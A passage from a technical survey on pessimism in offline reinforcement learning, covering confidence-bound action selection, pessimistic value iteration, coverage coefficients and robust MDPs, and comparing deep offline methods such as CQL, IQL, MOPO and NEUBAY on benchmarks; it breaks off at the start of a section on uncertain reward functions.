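Suppose a dataset covers 101 actions whose rewards are always 0 or 1. A hundred of them have a true mean of 0.5 and were tried once each. The last has a true mean of 0.9 and was tried a thousand times. About half of the single trials give a reward of 1, so dozens of the weaker actions have an average of 1, while the good action's average is close to 0.9. A greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest average, almost surely picks a weaker action and loses 0.4 in expected reward.

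A pessimistic learner ranks the actions by a lower confidence bound, a number that the true mean exceeds with high probability. For $n$ rewards between 0 and 1 with average $\hat\mu$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

$$\hat\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which fails with probability at most $\delta$. To make all 101 bounds hold together with probability 95%, the learner sets $\delta=0.05/101$. It then subtracts 1.95 from the average of an action with one trial and 0.06 from the average of an action with a thousand. The luckiest single trials have a bound of −0.95 and the good action has one of about 0.84, so the learner picks the good action.

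To see what this guarantees in general, let $\mu(a)$ be the true mean of action $a$, $b(a)$ the amount the learner subtracts, $\hat a$ its choice and $a^*$ the best action. If every average is within $b(a)$ of the truth, then

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(\hat a)\;\le\;\mu(a^*)-\big[\hat\mu(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\big]\;\le\;\mu(a^*)-\big[\hat\mu(a^*)-b(a^*)\big]\;\le\;2\,b(a^*).$$

The first step holds because $\hat a$ is at least as good as its bound, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest bound. The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action. Here the loss is at most about 0.12, and adding a million more actions with one trial each would raise this limit only to 0.18. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, believe that this inequality was already folklore.

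In the two-route example, the new route has succeeded on 7 of 10 trips. At 90% confidence, the Hoeffding lower bound on its success rate is about 0.36, so a pessimistic driver stays on the known route, worth 0.6. If the success rate stayed at 0.7, the bound would pass 0.6 only after 116 trips. Hoeffding's inequality is loose, and with an exact binomial bound, 35 successes in 50 trips would be enough. Either way, someone else has to make the additional trips, because the pessimistic driver never takes the new route.

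### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this reasoning to episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Write $\mathbb{B}_hV$ for the true backup at step $h$, which is the expected reward plus the expected value $V$ of the next state, and $\hat{\mathbb{B}}_hV$ for an estimate of it from the data. The learner needs a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ such that, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

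$$\big|\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)-\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for all states, actions and steps at once. If the learner estimates by counting, the penalty shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations of the pair. Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Set $\hat V_{H+1}$ to zero everywhere.
2. At step $h$, estimate the backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$ for every state and action, and subtract $\Gamma_h$.
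3. Clip the result to lie between 0 and $H-h+1$, the range of possible returns from that step on, and call it $\hat Q_h$.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, store that value as $\hat V_h$, and go back one step.

The penalty is the exploration bonus from online learning with its sign reversed, so an offline learner avoids rare actions instead of trying them.

For the proof, let $\iota_h=\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1}-\hat Q_h$ be the amount by which the stored value falls short of the true backup. The unpenalized estimate is within $\Gamma_h$ of the truth in either direction. After the subtraction it can't be too high, and it is at most $2\Gamma_h$ too low, so

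$$0\le\iota_h(s,a)\le2\,\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

Clipping doesn't affect this, because the true backup lies in the same range.

Now follow the learned policy $\hat\pi$ from the start. Adding up the shortfalls along its path gives $V^{\hat\pi}_1-\hat V_1=\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]\ge0$, so the policy earns at least what the algorithm predicted. Next, follow the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The learner chose the highest $\hat Q_h$ in every state, so $\hat V_h$ is never below the stored value of the action $\pi^*$ would take. This gives $V^*_1-\hat V_1\le\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]$. Combining the two,

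$$V^*_1-V^{\hat\pi}_1\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,2\,\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+\dots+2\,\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\,\big].$$

The loss is at most twice the total uncertainty penalty along the optimal policy's path. If the penalty is 0.05 at each of the path's 20 steps, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 20, however little data there is off that path.

Without the penalty, $\iota_h$ could lie anywhere between $-\Gamma_h$ and $\Gamma_h$, and the same argument would give

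$$\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Gamma_h].$$

The second sum is taken along the learned policy's path, which maximization steers toward overestimated actions with little data. Jin and colleagues call this effect "spurious correlation" because the same data determine both the policy and the errors. Pessimism removes the second sum and doubles the first.

They work out the penalty for linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. It is

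$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the observations at step $h$. The penalty is small when the data contain many observations with similar features. The multiplier $\beta$ is of order $dH$, ignoring logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which its expected loss, relative to the same sum without $\beta$, is at least a constant. In that sense, no algorithm can improve on theirs by more than a factor that depends on $d$ and $H$.

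The theorem places no condition on how the data collector chose actions, but the data must come from the environment in which the learned policy will act.

### Coverage of one policy instead of all

The proof works with any policy in place of $\pi^*$, because the learner picks the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. A pessimistic learner therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover the optimal policy poorly.

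The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair and $d^D(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the data distribution. If a policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, its coefficient is at least 20. In the opening example, which has 1,100 observations, the coefficient is 1.1 for the good action and 1,100 for each of the others.

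*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) compares the guarantees with and without pessimism. Without pessimism, the bound on the loss grows with $\sqrt{\max_\pi C_\pi/n}$, so the dataset has to cover every policy the learner might consider. Pessimism replaces the maximum with the value of $C_\pi$ for the one policy the learner competes with, so the bound grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$.

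The difference can be very large. Suppose every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in a branching tree with two actions at each of 20 steps. The tree has about a million paths, so however someone collects the data, some policy has a coefficient of at least a million. But if half of the recorded episodes follow the best path, the best policy has a coefficient of at most 2. The policy that collected the data always has a coefficient of 1, so given enough data, a pessimistic learner should do at least about as well as that policy.

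If the dataset lacks a state-action pair that the policy visits, $C_\pi$ is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the value functions are linear in known features. Jiang and Xie show that the data then only have to cover the policy's average feature vector, which is possible without containing every state the policy visits. Coverage then depends on the features being right, which can't be checked in states missing from the data.

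### Bellman-consistent pessimism

A learner can be pessimistic about whole policies by estimating each policy's value and subtracting an error bound proportional to $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$. In a one-step problem, the learner knows $C_\pi$ because it is the inverse of the action's share of the data. In an MDP, $C_\pi$ depends on how often the policy would visit each state, which depends on the unknown transition kernel.

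Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around this. Their learner starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate action-value functions, for instance all linear functions of some features. For each policy, it keeps the candidates that nearly satisfy that policy's Bellman equation on the data. These form the version space of the policy. To test a candidate $f$, the learner computes

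$$\mathcal{L}(f',f,\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal{E}(f,\pi)=\mathcal{L}(f,f,\pi)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{L}(f',f,\pi),$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions $\pi$ takes in $s'$. The first loss is large partly because next states are random, and even the true value function can't predict them. The minimum estimates that noise, so $\mathcal{E}$ measures only the candidate's own inconsistency. The learner then solves

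$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f:\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon}f(s_0,\pi).$$

Pessimism now applies once, to the value at the initial state $s_0$, instead of at every state and action. The earlier example of ten road segments, with independent errors of about a minute each, shows why this can be less cautious. Separate bounds on the segments added 25.8 minutes to the trip. A version space instead limits the sum of the squared errors, which is below 18.3 with probability 95%, so the largest total error it allows is $\sqrt{10\times18.3}$, or 13.5 minutes. This is smaller because a large error on one segment leaves less room for errors on the others, but it is still well above the 95th percentile of the total error, which is 5.2 minutes.

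The method also needs weaker assumptions about $\mathcal{F}$. The standard assumption, Bellman completeness, is that the class contains the backup of each of its functions. Pointwise penalties require more, because subtracting a penalty can produce a function outside the class, and the class must contain that function's backup too. For the version-space method, Jiang and Xie show that completeness is necessary only for the policy the learner competes with. For every other policy, it is enough that the class contains the true value function, since the lower bound is then valid even if it is loose. Enlarging the class doesn't guarantee completeness, because the class must also contain the backup of each added function.

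Xie and colleagues also show that poor coverage does little harm if all the functions in the version space agree on the states missing from the data. In linear MDPs with few actions, their method needs about $d$ times fewer samples than Jin and colleagues' method.

Searching over all policies is infeasible in general, so the paper also gives a practical version with somewhat weaker guarantees. This version replaces the constraint with a penalty, minimizing $f(s_0,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)$ to find a pessimistic value function for the current policy. It then shifts the policy slightly toward the actions to which this function assigns high values, and repeats. For linear function classes, the minimization is a convex quadratic program.

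### The robust MDP behind each method

Pessimistic model-based methods are the closest to the robust planning of earlier sections. The learner estimates the kernel, builds an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ from the data and maximizes the worst-case return. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true kernel $P^*$, then

$$R(\pi^*,P^*)-R(\hat\pi,P^*)\;\le\;R(\pi^*,P^*)-\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi^*,P).$$

This is because the learned policy's true return is at least its robust value, which is at least the robust value of $\pi^*$. Wide uncertainty about pairs that $\pi^*$ rarely reaches barely lowers the robust value of $\pi^*$, so single-policy coverage is again enough. A simpler method subtracts a fixed penalty from the estimated rewards and then plans with the estimated kernel, instead of searching for the worst one.

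Apart from the clipping, pessimistic value iteration also solves a robust MDP. Subtracting $\Gamma_h$ has the same effect as fixing the kernel at its estimate and letting an adversary lower each reward by up to $\Gamma_h$. The resulting set of models only has to contain rewards that, combined with the estimated kernel, reproduce the true backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$, so it need not contain the true model. Petrik and Russell made a similar point about uncertainty sets of kernels.

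For the version-space method, take any candidate $f$ and define the reward

$$r_f(s,a)=f(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s',\pi).$$

$f$ is exactly the action-value function of $\pi$ under this reward and the true kernel. The adversary therefore chooses among altered reward functions, and the constraint limits the average squared alteration over the data. This set is not rectangular, since a large change at one state-action pair leaves less room for changes at others, and it differs from policy to policy. Xie and colleagues describe the common aim of such methods as doing well in the "worst possible MDP that is consistent with the observed dataset".

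### Double pessimism

All of these guarantees assume that the environment will stay the same after training. Double pessimism protects against thin data and a later change together. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of training kernels that the data leave plausible, and let $\mathcal{U}(P)$ contain the kernels that $P$ might change into after deployment. The learner solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}(P)}R(\pi,Q).$$

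More data shrink $\mathcal{C}$ but not $\mathcal{U}(P)$. Suppose roadworks could lower the new route's success rate by 0.05. At an observed rate of 0.7, the Hoeffding bound then has to reach 0.65 before the driver should switch, which takes 461 trips instead of 116.

The proof for model-based methods carries over, with the robust value in place of the return. The learner's loss in robust value is at most the uncertainty that the data leave about the best robust policy's robust value. But the coverage requirement becomes stricter. A policy might visit a breakdown state on 1% of steps in training and on 10% under the worst kernel. Even if the same policy collected the data, its coefficient is 1 for the ordinary problem and at least 10 for the robust one. If the worst kernel leads to a state that never occurs in training, the coefficient is infinite. Lu and colleagues found the same obstacle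 in online robust learning. A penalty doesn't remove it, because the learner can assign the unseen state a low value but has no data for choosing an action there.

### Is pessimism optimal?

The opening example favors pessimism because the well-tested action has the higher mean. If the means are reversed, so that the action with a thousand trials has a mean of 0.5 and the hundred actions with one trial each have a mean of 0.9, the pessimistic learner still picks the well-tested action and now loses 0.4. A greedy learner and an optimistic learner, which ranks actions by an upper confidence bound, both pick an action whose single trial went well and lose nothing.

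Xiao and colleagues turned this symmetry into a theorem. They study problems with $k$ actions and one step, and rules that choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of observations of action $i$. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. For fixed counts, they prove that every rule in this family with $|\alpha|$ below a standard confidence width has a worst-case expected loss of order $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, up to logarithms. No algorithm of any kind can do substantially better. In the worst problem for each rule, the least-tested action is the one that matters, either because it is good and the rule ignores it or because it is bad and the rule picks it.

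One could instead ask for a rule that is close to the best possible on every problem, as the best online bandit algorithms are. Xiao and colleagues prove that no such rule exists in the offline setting. With two actions, a rule biased toward either action does very well when that action is better, but no single rule can match both biased rules. As the data grow, the ratio of any rule's loss to the best achievable loss becomes arbitrarily large on some problem. However, the loss itself can be tiny even when this ratio is large. With 100 observations of each action, the proof's construction has true means of 1 and 0, and even the greedy rule picks the worse action in fewer than one in a trillion datasets.

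The rules differ in what they require of the data. Pessimism works if at least one good action is well tested, whereas optimism works if there is a good action and all the worse ones are well tested, which is usually harder to satisfy. Suppose that 5 of 10 actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Then the upper bound on the loss is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic rule with probability at least 99.6%. In simulations, pessimism did best on half of the problems with two actions, and this share approached 100% as the number of actions grew. This argument assumes that the amount of data about an action is unrelated to its quality. Pessimism has a further advantage if the data collector was competent, but it can lose to optimism if the collector avoided the best actions.

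The finer criterion that Xiao and colleagues propose compares the loss on each problem with the difficulty of predicting the best action's value. For an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ with expected loss $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{A},\theta)$ on problem $\theta$, it is

$$\sup_\theta\frac{\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{A},\theta)}{\mathcal{E}^*(\theta)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}^*(\theta)$ is the smallest expected error in estimating the best action's mean among estimators that are given the identity of the best action and are nearly optimal in the worst case. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of observations. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio divided by $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows without limit on some datasets.

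In the opening example, the average of a thousand trials differs from the good action's mean by about 0.008, so the greedy learner's loss of 0.4 is more than 50 times the prediction error. In the reversed example, a single trial differs from the mean by 0.18 on average, so the pessimist's loss of 0.4 is only about twice the error. The lower bound of Jin and colleagues similarly divides the loss by the uncertainty along the optimal path. Under both criteria, missing a good option counts for less when the data barely cover it, so someone who expects the best options to be untested has no reason to accept either criterion.

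A designer who already has a working policy may care more about avoiding a worse one. In the opening example, the data collector averaged 0.86, so the greedy learner's choice, worth 0.5, is 0.36 worse. In the reversed example, the collector averaged 0.54, and the pessimist's choice is only 0.04 worse.

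## Pessimism in deep offline reinforcement learning

The bounds in the previous section subtract a penalty that shrinks as an action occurs more often in a state. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. Deep offline methods, which represent values, policies or models with neural networks, therefore need a substitute for the count.

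### Penalizing values and staying near the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and coauthors introduced in 2020, lowers the action values directly. It trains a network $Q$ to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $y$ is the Bellman target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The last term fits $Q$ to the Bellman equation. The terms multiplied by $\alpha$ push down the highest values in each state and push up the values of recorded actions.

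If the learner could store a separate value for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the action's share of the recorded decisions in that state, and $\mu$ is proportional to $e^{Q}$. Suppose one action makes up 90% of the decisions and another 10%, with $\alpha=1$. If their final values are equal, $\mu$ is 0.5 for each, so the rare action's value has fallen by 4 and the common action's has risen by 0.44. The rare action therefore needs a target about 4.4 higher than the common action's to reach the same value. At a fixed $\alpha$, this gap is the same whether the data contain ten trials of the rare action or ten thousand.

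TD3+BC, published by Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu in 2021, restricts the policy instead. It adds behavioral cloning, which is supervised imitation of the recorded actions, to a standard algorithm called TD3:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\|\pi(s)-a\|^2\big].$$

TD3+BC uses distance from the recorded action in place of uncertainty, which makes sense only if the recorded actions are worth imitating. Lin and colleagues list TD3+BC scores of 10.2, 11.0 and 1.4 for three simulated robots with data from random policies, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

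Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Ilya Kostrikov and coauthors, never evaluates an action outside the data. It fits a state value $V$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ toward $r+\gamma V(s')$. With two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.9 at $\tau=0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then imitates recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with $Q-V$.

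Ni and colleagues show that backing up only the best recorded action solves a robust MDP in which every unrecorded action leads to the lowest possible reward forever. But this rule does not penalize any action recorded at least once, so it would repeat the greedy learner's mistake in the previous section's example, where the data include all 101 actions.

### Penalizing a learned model

Model-based methods train networks to predict the next state and reward, then let the policy practice on imagined sequences called rollouts. MOPO, introduced by Tianhe Yu and coauthors in 2020, replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

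$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

If the penalty $\lambda u$ always exceeded the effect of the model's error, the penalized return would be a lower bound on the true return. In practice, $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state. This mainly measures randomness in the environment, which is risk rather than ambiguity, so a noisy transition can carry a large penalty even if it occurs often in the data.

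MOReL, from the same year, sends a rollout to an absorbing state with a large negative reward when disagreement between the networks exceeds a threshold. MOReL then doesn't need to estimate what would have followed, and Ni and colleagues credit this for its ability to plan up to 500 steps ahead. MOPO typically stops after 1 to 5 steps and uses its own value estimate for the rest of the return, which is called bootstrapping.

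RAMBO, introduced by Marc Rigter and coauthors in 2022, trains the adversary as part of the model:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_m\;J(\pi,m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathrm{div}\big(m(s,a),m_D(s,a)\big)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

$J$ is the expected return, $m_D$ is the model fitted to the data and $\mathrm{div}$ is a distance such as total variation. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the data. The constraint averages over recorded pairs, so it does not limit predictions elsewhere. The way neural networks generalize keeps those predictions plausible, but the theory does not describe this generalization.

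### How well ensembles track error

The theorem on pessimistic value iteration requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error at every state and action. Ensemble disagreement isn't guaranteed to meet this requirement, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

Ni and colleagues compared ensemble disagreement with actual error in 18 settings. They replayed recorded action sequences through ensembles of 100 networks and measured how far the predicted states drifted from the recorded ones. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.80 in one setting, where the training and test data came from the same dataset, but below 0.6 in 5 of the 18. These errors include drift from earlier steps, so the test doesn't isolate the error of a single prediction.

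Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't restore the lower bound. If every error were ten times its estimate, the correlation would be 1, but the penalty would still be too small. A larger $\lambda$ could correct the scale, but researchers usually tune such settings by running the policies in the true environment, which a purely offline learner can't do.

The penalty may also be correcting value overestimation that model error doesn't cause. Ni and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Anya Sims and coauthors that short-rollout methods badly overestimate values when they use the true dynamics instead of a learned model. A better model can produce a worse policy because the penalty vanishes when there is no model error, while short rollouts still end in states whose values the learner uses but never updates.

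### Good behavior from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of the agents trained on these altered rewards still performed well, and maximizing those rewards can't explain why.

They attribute this to pessimism, which gives the agent a reason to stay where it has data. Suppose an unrecorded action counts as $-1$ per step forever, which totals $-100$ at $\gamma=0.99$. If a robot's data show steady walking with a false reward of $-0.5$ per step, walking forever is worth $-50$, so the robot keeps walking. If the dataset also contained a way to lie still at a false reward of 0, the robot would choose that instead.

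The effect therefore depends on data that contain little bad behavior. It can make an agent safer when its reward is wrong, but it also makes a high benchmark score weak evidence that the agent learned from the reward.

### Is value learning the bottleneck?

Pessimistic methods aim mainly to correct value estimates. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) varied the method for learning values separately from the method for turning them into a policy, and found that the policy method often mattered more. Following the slope of $Q$ while staying near the data, as TD3+BC does, usually worked better than the weighted imitation in IQL. If the recorded actions are 0.2 and 0.4 and $Q$ peaks at 0.5, a weighted average of the actions can't exceed 0.4, but a policy that follows the slope can.

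They also found that policies often acted well in states from the dataset but failed in new states they reached at test time. A pessimistic value function doesn't determine how the policy network acts in those new states. Broader data helped, even when the recorded behavior was worse, and so did training the policy further at test time.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

NEUBAY, the algorithm Ni and colleagues introduced in December 2025, drops the penalty and maximizes average return over an ensemble:

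$$\max_\pi\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(\pi,m_i).$$

The ensemble approximates a posterior, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the policy has a memory so that it can adapt during an episode. In the slot-machine example, the networks' outputs differed about ten times as much for the arm missing from the data as for the recorded arm.

Ni and colleagues also offer a theorem that a Bayesian policy can outperform a robust one, but the experiments are better evidence for this. The theorem's lower bound on the robust policy's loss comes from an argument that applies to any policy estimated from the data, including the Bayesian one, so it doesn't separate the two approaches.

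Without a penalty, overestimation returns, and NEUBAY controls it by planning further ahead. If a rollout lasts $H$ steps before bootstrapping, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the final value estimate contributes at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$ at the start. At $\gamma=0.99$, 95% of the error remains after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The bound concerns value under the model, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which accumulate over a long rollout. The algorithm limits these as follows:

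1. Train 128 networks on the data and keep the 100 with the lowest validation error.
2. Start from a random moment in a recorded episode, give the policy the history up to that point, and use one network for the whole rollout.
3. Stop when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset, or when the episode ends.
4. Train the policy and value networks on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps.

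MOReL heavily penalizes crossing its threshold, whereas NEUBAY stops the rollout at its threshold and bootstraps. NEUBAY also uses layer normalization, which rescales the features inside each network, limiting how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without layer normalization, the largest errors exploded in 16 of the 18 settings. The value targets are still somewhat cautious because they use the lower of two estimates drawn from ten, but Ni and colleagues consider this secondary.

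They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets: 12 of simulated locomotion from the D4RL benchmark, 9 of locomotion from NeoRL, whose data come from more deterministic policies, 6 of a robotic hand and 6 of an ant-shaped robot in a maze. It had the highest mean score on 7 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. The best pessimistic model-based method had a higher average on all four groups:

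| Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant maze | 28.9 | 64.9 |

Most of the comparison scores come from other papers, some of which used different amounts of training. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset in the true environment, as is common for these benchmarks.

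NEUBAY needed long rollouts to perform well. On D4RL locomotion, shortening them by lowering the stopping threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the dataset cut the average score from 80.1 to 45.1. At the 90th percentile, which allowed only about 1 to 10 steps, it fell to 22.5. Removing memory lowered the D4RL locomotion score to 75.8 but gave 66.8 on NeoRL, slightly better than the full algorithm, so test-time adaptation can't explain all of NEUBAY's performance.

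Long rollouts also work with pessimism. Ni and colleagues cite a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that plans through full 1,000-step episodes and performs well with an uncertainty penalty. Its rollouts help most when the penalty is strong.

### Averaging over the worst models

Lin and colleagues' method, PhyB (June 2026), lies between the Bayesian average and the worst case. For each state and action, it draws $N$ models from a pool, ranks them by the value $q_i$ they predict for the next state, and keeps the lowest $k$. It then uses the backup

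$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i q_i,\qquad \alpha_i\propto e^{-q_i/\lambda}.$$

The defaults are $N=10$, $k=5$ and $\lambda=0.33$. If three retained models predict 9, 9.5 and 10, their weights are 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04, and the average is 9.1. If they predict 90, 95 and 100, almost all the weight falls on 90. The average therefore approaches the lowest retained prediction when the models disagree strongly, and the method needs no separate uncertainty estimate.

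The theoretical guarantees are weak at these settings. The proof that repeated backups converge requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\gamma/\big(2(1-\gamma)\big)$ times the largest spread of values across models. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.33$, it applies only if the models' values differ by less than about 0.007. The lower-bound theorem also allows the estimated value to exceed the true value by up to $\lambda\gamma\log k/(1-\gamma)$, about 53 units of return at these settings, even if the ensemble is certain to contain the true model.

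PhyB averaged 91.0 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the next-best method in the comparison. Replacing the weighted average with a single model from the retained subset lowered the score on all 12 datasets tested. On a currency-trading task with a noisy exchange rate, PhyB scored 101.6, which was within the margin of error of TD3+BC (100.4) and RAMBO (99.6). MOPO scored 64.7, as one might expect if its penalty treats noise as model uncertainty.

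### When pessimism helps

The table shows scores on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, averaged over three robots for each type of data. "Medium" data come from one partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from the whole training run up to that level, and "medium-expert" data from a medium policy and an expert. VIPO is a 2025 pessimistic method that also trains its model to predict consistent values. The scores for MOReL and PhyB come from Lin and colleagues, and the others from Ni and colleagues.

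| Method | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (2020) | 14.0 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 100.3 | 61.6 |
| MOReL (2020) | 31.0 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 97.8 | 64.3 |
| MOPO (2020, later tuning) | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| RAMBO (2022) | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| VIPO (2025) | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |
| NEUBAY (2025) | 31.9 | 94.0 | 79.7 | 115.0 | 80.1 |
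| PhyB (2026) | 30.7 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 112.8 | 81.7 |

The older scores are now mainly of historical interest. The three recent methods have similar scores except on medium data, where coverage is narrow. NEUBAY trails there only because it scored 54.2 on the hopper robot. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised that score to 105.8.

Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY's results varied more clearly with coverage. When the behavior was of medium quality, it was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On a small set of human demonstrations of pen manipulation, it scored 20.8, compared with 78.5 for IQL and 103.2 for ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC. But a penalty doesn't always help with narrow data. In the ant mazes where NEUBAY had some success, even a small penalty lowered its average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

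The evidence is mixed on whether low-quality data call for more pessimism. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, and heavy penalties made it worse on 6 of the 8 tested. Lin and colleagues conclude that poor data do call for more pessimism, but their results on random data support this only weakly. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.2, which increases pessimism, raised one robot's score by 3%, left another's almost unchanged and lowered the third's by 5%. On expert data, raising $\lambda$ to 1 improved all three scores by 1 to 5%.

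With near-expert data, a designer could also skip value learning and imitate the expert. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two for problems where the total return is at most 1. With $S$ states, effective horizon $H$, $n$ observations and coverage coefficient $C$ for the optimal policy, their bounds on the loss are roughly

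$$\frac{(C-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{n}\quad\text{for cloning},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{n}}+\frac{CSH}{n}\quad\text{for pessimism}.$$

With 100 states, a horizon of 100, a million observations and perfect expert data ($C=1$), the bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for pessimism. At $C=1.01$, the cloning bound rises to 0.51, while the pessimistic bound stays at 0.11. More data shrink the pessimistic bound toward zero, but the cloning bound stays at 0.5 or above because a cloned policy also copies the expert's mistakes.

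These are upper bounds, so they don't show which method will perform better on a particular problem. Kumar and colleagues also identify conditions that favor offline reinforcement learning even with expert data, such as when the agent must choose exactly the expert's action in only a few states. On long tasks, they find that a pessimistic learner with imperfect but sufficiently varied data can outperform a policy cloned from expert data.

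## Uncertain and learned reward functions

Most of the methods so far assume the reward function is correct and guard against other errors. But a designer may forget to penalize something, and a reward model trained on human judgments can be wrong wherever those judgments are wrong or missing. A later section covers the separate problem of an agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the transition kernel is known, planning against uncertain rewards is much easier than planning against an uncertain kernel.

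### Why uncertain rewards are easier

A policy's return is $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, where $x(s,a)$ is the discounted visit count used earlier for the percentile criterion. If the transition kernel is known, the counts are fixed for a given policy, so its return is linear in the reward.

Grand-Clément uses this to prove that some stationary policy is optimal for any compact set of reward functions, rectangular or not. The visit counts determine the return under every reward function in the set, and a policy with memory can't produce any counts that a stationary policy can't. With a finite list of candidate rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and a starting distribution $p_0$, the planner only has to solve a linear program:

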